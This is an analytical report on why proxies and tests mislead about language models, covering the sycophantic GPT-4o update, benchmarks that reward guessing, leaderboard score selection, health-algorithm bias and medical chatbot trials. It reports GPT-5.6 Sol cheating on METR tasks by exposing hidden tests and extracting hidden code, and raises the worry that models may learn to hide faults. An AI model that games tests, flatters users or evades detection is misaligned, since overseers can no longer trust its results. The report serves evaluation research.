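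Checking a model's output will therefore take much more work for some tasks than for others. A developer can run a program and see whether it works. To be sure that a summary of a contract has left nothing out, a lawyer has to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the lawyer saves time only when she has enough evidence that the summaries are reliable to stop reading everything herself.

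Misfit is most likely to persist where other people also have to handle the work. An employee can reorganise her own day around a language model but not her reviewer's, and she may make his worse by sending him twice as much. Her organisation can change its procedures, as the Thai team and the software company both did, but this took the software company most of a year, even with willing management and no spending limits. A large speed-up on a single task is therefore a poor predictor of how much more an organisation will soon produce, and the older cases are still useful warnings of this.

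These earlier failures are less useful for predicting that the gains will never come. A more capable model can take over the next step of the work as well as the first, which computer-aided mammography never could. How soon that helps will depend partly on who has to give permission. A software company can decide on its own to let a program review its code, while a hospital that wants a program to sign its reports needs its regulator and its insurer to agree.

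## Training and scoring on a stand-in for the real goal

A program can be accurate and suit the work around it but still leave people no better off if its developers optimised a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about, as star ratings did at Netflix. Developers use proxies because the real outcome is often slow or expensive to measure. For example, it might take ten years to learn whether a piece of medical advice was good, which is too long to wait before training a program to give it.

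A proxy can serve as a label, a selection score or a reward. A label is the "right answer" that a program learns to reproduce from past records. Developers fix it before training starts, and the program can only predict it well or badly. Developers use a selection score to choose between finished versions of a program, and they keep the version that scored highest, whatever the reason. A reward is a signal that further training pushes the program to raise. This training repeats that kind of selection many times and changes the program a little each time.

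### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both versions in a critique of a public ranking of chatbots.

The law can hold even for a measure that has tracked the goal well, which is usually why people chose it. Suppose an insurer's program drafts answers to customers' questions. Customers give four stars to the 79% of drafts that are correct and two stars to the 20% that are plainly wrong. The other 1% are wrong but tell customers what they hoped to hear, and these get five stars. Ratings are a good guide to these drafts, because nearly 99% of the answers with four or more stars are correct.

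Now the insurer has the program write *n* drafts for each question and sends the one that will get the highest rating. The customer receives a correct answer if none of the drafts is a pleasing falsehood and at least one is correct, which has the probability

$$0.99^n-0.20^n$$

| Drafts per question | Average rating | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 79% |
| 2 | 3.94 | 94% |
| 10 | 4.10 | 90% |
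| 100 | 4.63 | 37% |

Choosing between two drafts helps a great deal. With 100 drafts, most customers get a wrong answer and the insurer gets its best ratings ever, even though the customers and the program haven't changed. Pleasing falsehoods were too rare to affect the averages until the selection became much stronger. Checking the proxy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under heavy optimisation.

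A proxy fails in this way when some outputs score well without serving the goal, and training or selection searches hard enough to find them. If no wrong answer could earn more stars than a right one, extra drafts would only help.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems give their sickest patients extra nurses and appointments, and use software to choose these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurers already have on file.

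Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, so cost tracks need fairly well. But cost also depends on whether people get treated. Kusner and Loftus, in a commentary printed with the article in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that patients who cannot get treatment cost less by definition. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

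The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Yet at the score that triggered automatic referral for extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this bias because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, and a more accurate cost predictor would have had the same bias.

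Doctors helped decide which patients enrolled, but they hardly changed the share who were Black. That share was 19.2%, and it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The article gives two estimates of what a remedy would do. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which shows how large the gap was but not what a new label would do. To measure that, the team trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data. In the top 3% of predicted risk, 14.1% of patients were Black when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

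The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The study did not test whether anybody's health improved. A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. But the study had also found the original disparity in blood pressure and blood tests, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses could not fully explain it.

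Mondal and Bhardwaj group this case with several from generative AI under the name "proxy displacement", which means treating an easy metric as a valid measure of something harder. One of their examples is code that does well on functional tests but has security holes in nearly 40% of solutions. That figure comes from an early version of GitHub's Copilot on tasks picked for their security risks, so it is a poor guide to ordinary code now. The comparison is also loose, because the cost algorithm was trained on the wrong target, while the coding tests left security out.

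### Training on approval

The cost algorithm learned to predict hospital bills that were already recorded, so its predictions could not change them. Developers also train a language model on people's reactions to its answers, so an answer can earn a high rating by pleasing the rater, whether or not it helps.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. The company then gives it requests, rates its replies with a set of reward signals, and adjusts it to make highly rated replies more likely. Developers may also use automatic graders, such as tests that check whether a program runs correctly.

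Broad training also makes the problem harder because a language model can do more than the cost algorithm, which could only output a number. It can write anything and, with the right tools, run commands on a computer. This gives it many more ways to earn a high score without doing what people wanted, and training reinforces any that work.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

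The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings-based reward.

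OpenAI also relied on misleading proxies when it decided to release the update. Its standard tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. If training has made a model too eager for approval, a user trial like this one, which measures approval, will tend to count the fault as an improvement.

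### Tests that reward a guess

Researchers call a plausible falsehood stated by a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some errors of this kind begin in training, before any scoring. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that a model trained only to predict text gets wrong is at least the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

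Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know."

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first says it doesn't know, while the second guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, so a company that chooses by score will pick the second, even though it gives 30 false answers and the first gives none.

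Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, which doesn't match its own formula). The cautious model still scores 60. The guesser gains 10 points from its lucky answers, loses 90 for the others and ends on −20.

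Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. This establishes an incentive to guess, and developers plausibly respond to it, but the paper doesn't measure how many hallucinations the grading causes. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how companies use such tests but also had some interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the tests.

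Penalizing wrong answers is practical, and the radiology test RadLE 2.0 already does it. The right size for the penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote instead of using fixed answer keys. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

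Singh and colleagues found that in early 2025 the site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the same months.

Every score includes some luck, because a limited number of people vote. If a company submits *N* versions and publishes the highest score, it also tends to publish the luckiest. In symbols, with *ŝ* for a measured score,

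$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_N)\big]>\mathbb{E}[\hat s_k]$$

even when all the versions are equally good. The margins of error that Singh and colleagues report are mostly around 20 points, which implies a typical error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average.

To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. The 17-point gap is within the margins of error, so it shows only that luck can move a model several places. The 38-point gap may be partly real, and in that case a company that publishes the better version has found something voters like. These trials are small, but they are better evidence than the paper's simulation,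 for which it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Training on the voters' tastes can raise a score much further than luck can. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on an automatic test that closely matches the site's rankings, but the model gained little on other tasks. This is close to a direct demonstration of Goodhart's law in a model that already had broad training.

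The sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a reply is to typical users rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is fair, since voters mostly judge a single exchange. But voters may also prefer a reply because it is correct or useful, and Singh and colleagues did not separate those reasons from persuasion.

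### Cheating on software tasks

Automatic graders don't respond to flattery, but they have loopholes. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model submitted early attempts containing hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

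METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

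Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, so the scores on a few of them can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

For somebody who wants working software, a program that passes the tests only by exploiting a loophole is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure. It may understate the model's ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it had found no loophole. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect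 how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

None of the older failures closely resembles this. An error in METR's human timings could double or halve a horizon, but how cheating was counted changed this horizon by a factor of more than 20. A weak model would have struggled to find the loopholes, so this source of error can grow as models improve.

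### How far developers can correct for a proxy

Developers rarely rely on one signal. The cost algorithm had a single label, but OpenAI considers, among other things, whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. Extra signals can help a lot. If the insurer adds a fact-checker that catches 95% of the pleasing falsehoods, and customers get the highest-rated of the 100 drafts that pass, the answer is correct 95% of the time instead of 37%. But the falsehoods it misses still have the highest ratings, so accuracy falls to about 61% with 1,000 drafts. Stronger optimisation therefore needs better checks. A badly weighted signal can also cancel the benefit of a good one, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

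A company that runs its model on its own computers can also repair it after release. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o by the Sunday after the launch, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The cost algorithm was also repairable, but somebody had to find the fault first, and no single patient could have seen that equally ill people were getting different scores. Excessive flattery is obvious to many users, but invented facts are harder to notice because people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

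Some of these faults have become less common. Kalai and colleagues accept that further training reduces certain falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But detected faults can also decline because models get better at hiding them. METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by not training on the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for hiding its intentions there.

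Approval is likely to be a better proxy when users can check a reply before rating it. If they ask for help with a broken spreadsheet, they soon find out whether the formula works and rate the reply accordingly. But someone who asks whether a mole needs a doctor may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring reply within seconds and learn months later that it was wrong, long after the rating has gone into the training data.

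## What happens when the public uses the model directly

An untrained person who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to see a doctor about a mole chooses the task, writes the input, judges the answer and acts on it alone. Institutions used to divide these jobs among trained staff. In the Thai eye clinics, Google's program had one task, nurses supplied the one kind of photograph it accepted, and specialists dealt with doubtful cases.

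When the public uses a model directly, the outcome also depends on the users' skills, which a test of the model alone can't measure. People may not know which of their symptoms matter, or may fail to recognise the right answer among several.

### What people use the models for

Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's records to count about 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT's consumer accounts in July 2025. These users sent 18 billion messages a week, more than 70% of which were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

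Estimates of how much public chatbot use concerns health vary with what researchers count. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that up to a fifth of chatbot queries involve medical knowledge. It also cites a study of a single platform, where health and wellness made up over a quarter of conversations where people wanted personal guidance.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, so they consult the model before any professional hears about the problem.

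Researchers have studied health advice more closely than most everyday uses, partly because doctors can agree in advance on what a good answer would be.

### The Oxford trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Every scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

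Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

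The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant in between. The table shows percentages of cases.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model chose the right course of action, given the whole scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

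Participants using a model did much worse than the models did alone. Whichever model they used, fewer than 34.5% of their final answers named a relevant condition. The control group named one in 47% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of all model users combined (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that doctors call red flags.

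The groups were about equally good at choosing the right course of action. Around 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

In the trial, people who used a language model had a poorer idea than the control group of what might be wrong, but the care they chose was no worse. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warns that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous, which is a broader claim than these results support.

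The models' own errors also contributed to the wrong choices of care. Llama 3 alone was right only 48.8% of the time, not significantly better than the people who used it, and GPT-4o alone was wrong in more than a third of cases. A more accurate model could directly reduce those errors.

### Where the right answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points before participants had a right answer to consider, and by at least another 31 points afterwards.

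Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the model names a relevant condition, and *k* the share of those in which the participant keeps it. Leaving aside right answers that participants thought of themselves,

$$\text{share of right final answers}=m\times k$$

For GPT-4o, *m* was 65.7%, so *k* was at most about 53%. If a better model drew out every important detail and raised *m* to 94.7%, but users still kept only 53% of the right answers, they would be right about half the time, roughly as often as the control group. Breda and colleagues attribute the trial's poor result largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from the participants, but that can't explain why participants didn't keep right answers the model had already given them.

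Participants were poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants' own lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model answering alone can gain by giving a long list. A participant who copied down every condition GPT-4o mentioned would also have scored 65.7% without understanding any of them. Comparing the models' users with the control group is fairer, because all four groups filled in the same form.

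The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a right answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another, a model advised a participant who lived in the UK to call part of a US phone number and also to call the Australian emergency line.

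Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) to GPT-4o in very similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o should still have been more cautious with the first person, who had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also be signs of meningitis.

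Some participants judged the advice by how it sounded. One explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the model well, including one who steered Llama 3 to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

A trial with more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the same problem. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

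The exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Chance may have hidden some of the connection, because a few topics had very few questions, such as tinnitus with only six. But an exam question, like any prepared case, supplies the relevant facts, so even a much larger set of questions would not test whether participants can supply those facts themselves.

For the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario and instructions to act like someone without medical knowledge, then consulted one of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right care in all ten attempts or in none.

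The simulated results had no measurable relationship with real people's results for naming conditions, and a weak one for choosing care. Ten scenarios per model are too few to measure this precisely, so a better simulation might still be useful. These simulated patients would have made the models look almost twice as helpful as they were.

### Whether newer models would change the result

The three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder adds that the researchers connected to the models directly, without the standing instructions a company gives a product such as ChatGPT. A current product might ask better questions and give clearer advice.

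The participants were also acting from written descriptions. A person with real stomach pain doesn't have to memorize where it hurts and has a much stronger reason to think carefully about the advice. But real patients can also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

The control group could search the web, as people at home can. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024, but a control group using a search engine now would often read a language model's answer too, which would complicate a repeat of the trial.

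*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial outside medicine that used newer models, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 from August 2025. About 5% of the group with models completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no sign that people using the newer models performed as well as the models' test scores would suggest.

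Tests without real users also can't show what happens when the public uses newer medical products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, though other researchers dispute this result. Whether or not the figure is right, the test used scenarios written by clinicians, so it couldn't measure how often patients would follow good advice.

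### When the user leaves things out

The right reply to a vague message often depends on a detail the user hasn't mentioned. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, one-sided weakness would make a vague complaint an emergency, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only brief advice on self-care. A doctor would ask about such details, but a model that answers at once has to guess or cover every possibility. A long answer that mixes reassurance with emergency warnings leaves the user to decide which applies.

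Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, measured how missing details affect newer models. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. Complete conversations covered 40 clinical features, and the shortest covered eight. They gave the transcripts to two OpenAI models and asked for likely diagnoses, tests and follow-up.

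With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the true diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. When 80% of the information was missing, it still identified every case of ordinary migraine, but it found no more than half of the cases of some emergencies, including subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis.

The model hardly became more cautious when it had less information. For each proposed test, such as a brain scan, it could answer that it was too early to decide. It did so 5.2% of the time with complete histories and 13.8% of the time with the shortest ones. It listed about five possible diagnoses in both cases, although a doctor with so much less information would normally consider more.

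These percentages don't describe the average person with a headache. Migraine and tension headaches are far more common than the other diagnoses, so a real group of patients would contain many more easy cases. The patients were also simulated. Auger and Scott removed information according to a fixed scheme, while real people leave things out for their own reasons. The models received finished transcripts, so the study tests whether they held back when they knew too little, not how well they would have questioned a patient.

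Breda and colleagues at Google tested that on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people used the Fitbit health app to chat with one of five versions of a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose.

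Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the first five included the diagnosis a clinician had given the participant. The four interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 78% with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the instructions therefore recovered some of the information people would otherwise leave out, without a more capable model.

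In a sample of 517 cases, the system's list was also more accurate than the lists made by doctors who read the same conversation. Breda and Sunshine (2026) point out in *SymptomAI*, a shorter account of the study, that the doctors could not ask their own questions, so the comparison favours the system.

The study ended with the model's list of diagnoses. It did not test whether people then picked out the right diagnosis or went to the right place for care, and about half of the right answers in the Oxford conversations were lost at that stage. It also had no comparison group without AI. Its results are good evidence that a model can collect better information, but that is only part of helping somebody.

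People seem to welcome the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants rated a version of Gemini that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. They valued its questions even when the answer came several messages later. Companies may therefore be able to have their models ask for context without losing users.

### What continued use is evidence of

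Ordinary users choose which tool to use and what to use it for, whereas trial participants are assigned both. This freedom can make a model more useful than its average score suggests. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot equally often to reword letters and to plan train journeys. It does the letters well 90% of the time and gets the trains right 50% of the time, so it would score 70% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. After its mistakes make her miss a few trains, she uses it only for letters, and it then serves her well 90% of the time.

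Continued use of a chatbot is some evidence of its value, because people can drop one that serves them badly and have no outside reason to continue. By contrast, a nurse can't switch off the hospital's sepsis alarm, and American radiologists had a financial reason to use computer-aided mammography because Medicare paid extra for it.

This argument works only if users notice bad results, but a wrong explanation of a rash can read as fluently as a right one. Many rashes also clear up on their own, so someone who follows useless advice may recover and credit the chatbot.

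If *a* is the share of answers that are right and *d* is the share of wrong answers that the user notices, the share that seem satisfactory is

$$1-(1-a)\times d$$

Suppose a chatbot is right about spreadsheet formulas 80% of the time, and its user notices 90% of the errors because the totals look wrong. She will be satisfied with 82% of its answers. On medical questions it is right 60% of the time, but she notices 10% of the errors, so she will be satisfied with 96% of its answers. If she judges by experience, she will trust it more on medical questions, where it is wrong twice as often.

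In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had named fewer relevant conditions. They were also about as confident as the control group in their judgments of urgency. Unlike the control group, they had just used a model, so their greater willingness to recommend one may partly reflect familiarity. The trial still shows that people can think well of a model after using it, even when it hasn't improved their answers.

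The number of users is even less informative about how well a chatbot handles any particular use. People ask for help with writing far more often than they describe a dangerous headache, and they can judge a letter by reading it. A chatbot could keep hundreds of millions of users because it writes good letters, even if it gives poor medical advice.

Popularity also doesn't show what people would have done without the chatbot. Many of those who get a sound answer from one could have found it on a health service's website. Others would have asked nobody. A chatbot that is no more accurate than a website may still be worth using if it is quicker, explains things in the user's own language or answers follow-up questions at any hour. Continued use reflects these benefits, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure.

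### Failures and successes that nobody records

Several of the earlier failures were discovered because an institution had kept records. The University of Michigan's hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis, and anyone could compare Google's flu estimates with the CDC's figures. When somebody consults a chatbot at home, the company may keep the conversation and a hospital may later record a diagnosis, but normally nobody has both records.

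A shortage of documented failures is therefore weak evidence that direct use is safe. Successes can go unrecorded too, such as a man reaching hospital in time because a chatbot urged him to go. News stories can show that either kind of case happens, but not how often.

Research has only partly filled the gap. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. Their evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice came largely from asking people what they intended to do, and few researchers had observed what people did. Breda and colleagues asked participants what a clinician had told them, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 (about 9%) reported a diagnosis. Many of the others may never have seen a clinician.

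A larger study may do better. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with Included Health, which provides medical care online and so can compare a patient's conversation with the care that followed. But its patients already have access to clinicians, so the trial will be a less reliable guide to what happens when people ask a chatbot at home and never tell a doctor.

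## How language-model tests can mislead in either direction

Tests remain the main evidence of how well language models work because few records exist of what happens after people consult a chatbot at home. In the best-known failures before language models, the test scores were too high. A language model's score can also be too low, as GPT-4o's was when it lost marks for declining to answer medical questions whose pictures were missing.

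### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers claim to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty. They use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to measure multi-step reasoning, but they observe only whether the final answer matches an answer key. A model can match the key without reasoning if it has memorized the problem. It can also reason correctly and miss the key by writing "a dozen" instead of "12".

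Suppose a model can do a share *a* of the tasks in a benchmark. The grading wrongly rejects a share *r* of its good solutions, and the model gets credit for a share *g* of the tasks it can't do, through memory, luck or lenient marking. Its score is then

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)g$$

If a test rejects 10% of good solutions and gives a model credit for 20% of the tasks it can't do, a model that can do 30% of the tasks scores 41%, and one that can do 95% scores 86.5%. The weaker model's score is too high and the stronger model's is too low, so an improvement of 65 points looks like one of about 45. As models improve, wrongly rejected solutions matter more, because models produce more good solutions and there are fewer tasks they can't do.

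*Measuring what Matters*, whose lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the Oxford trial, examined how carefully researchers connect their benchmarks to the abilities they claim to measure. The team started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, narrowed them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts review the rest. These are the main counts for the 445 benchmarks that remained:

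- For 78.2%, the researchers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested idea, such as harmlessness.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- For 12.3%, the researchers took all the questions from whatever data was easy to get, and for another 27.0% they took some of them that way.
- 81.3% graded at least some answers by exact match.
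- For 53.4%, the researchers offered evidence of construct validity.
- For 16.0%, they used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Convenient questions can bias a score. Students sit AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's success there doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Scores reported without a margin of error can also mislead. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of one or two points may be luck.

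These percentages are approximate, because pairs of experts who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.52). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier. The review counted weaknesses in method but did not measure how much each one changed a score, which would require studying a single benchmark closely.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination pushes scores up, because a model may have seen the test questions or answers in training. SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of programming ability, was especially vulnerable. Each of its 500 problems gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it isn't shown, but anyone can find the report, the official fix and the tests on the web.

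Researchers can look for contamination in several ways. A developer can search its training data for the test questions, though the search may miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't search the data. Anyone can compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended, but the new questions may simply be harder, as Recht's new ImageNet photographs were. Researchers can also test whether the model can recite the material.

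OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version of the third method. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and 15 turns to try to get three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce them. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied wording from one problem's description and the new line of code when given little more than the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

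Reciting a fix is strong evidence that a model has seen it, but failing to recite it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't, because training can help a model find a solution without enabling it to quote it. In its audit, OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

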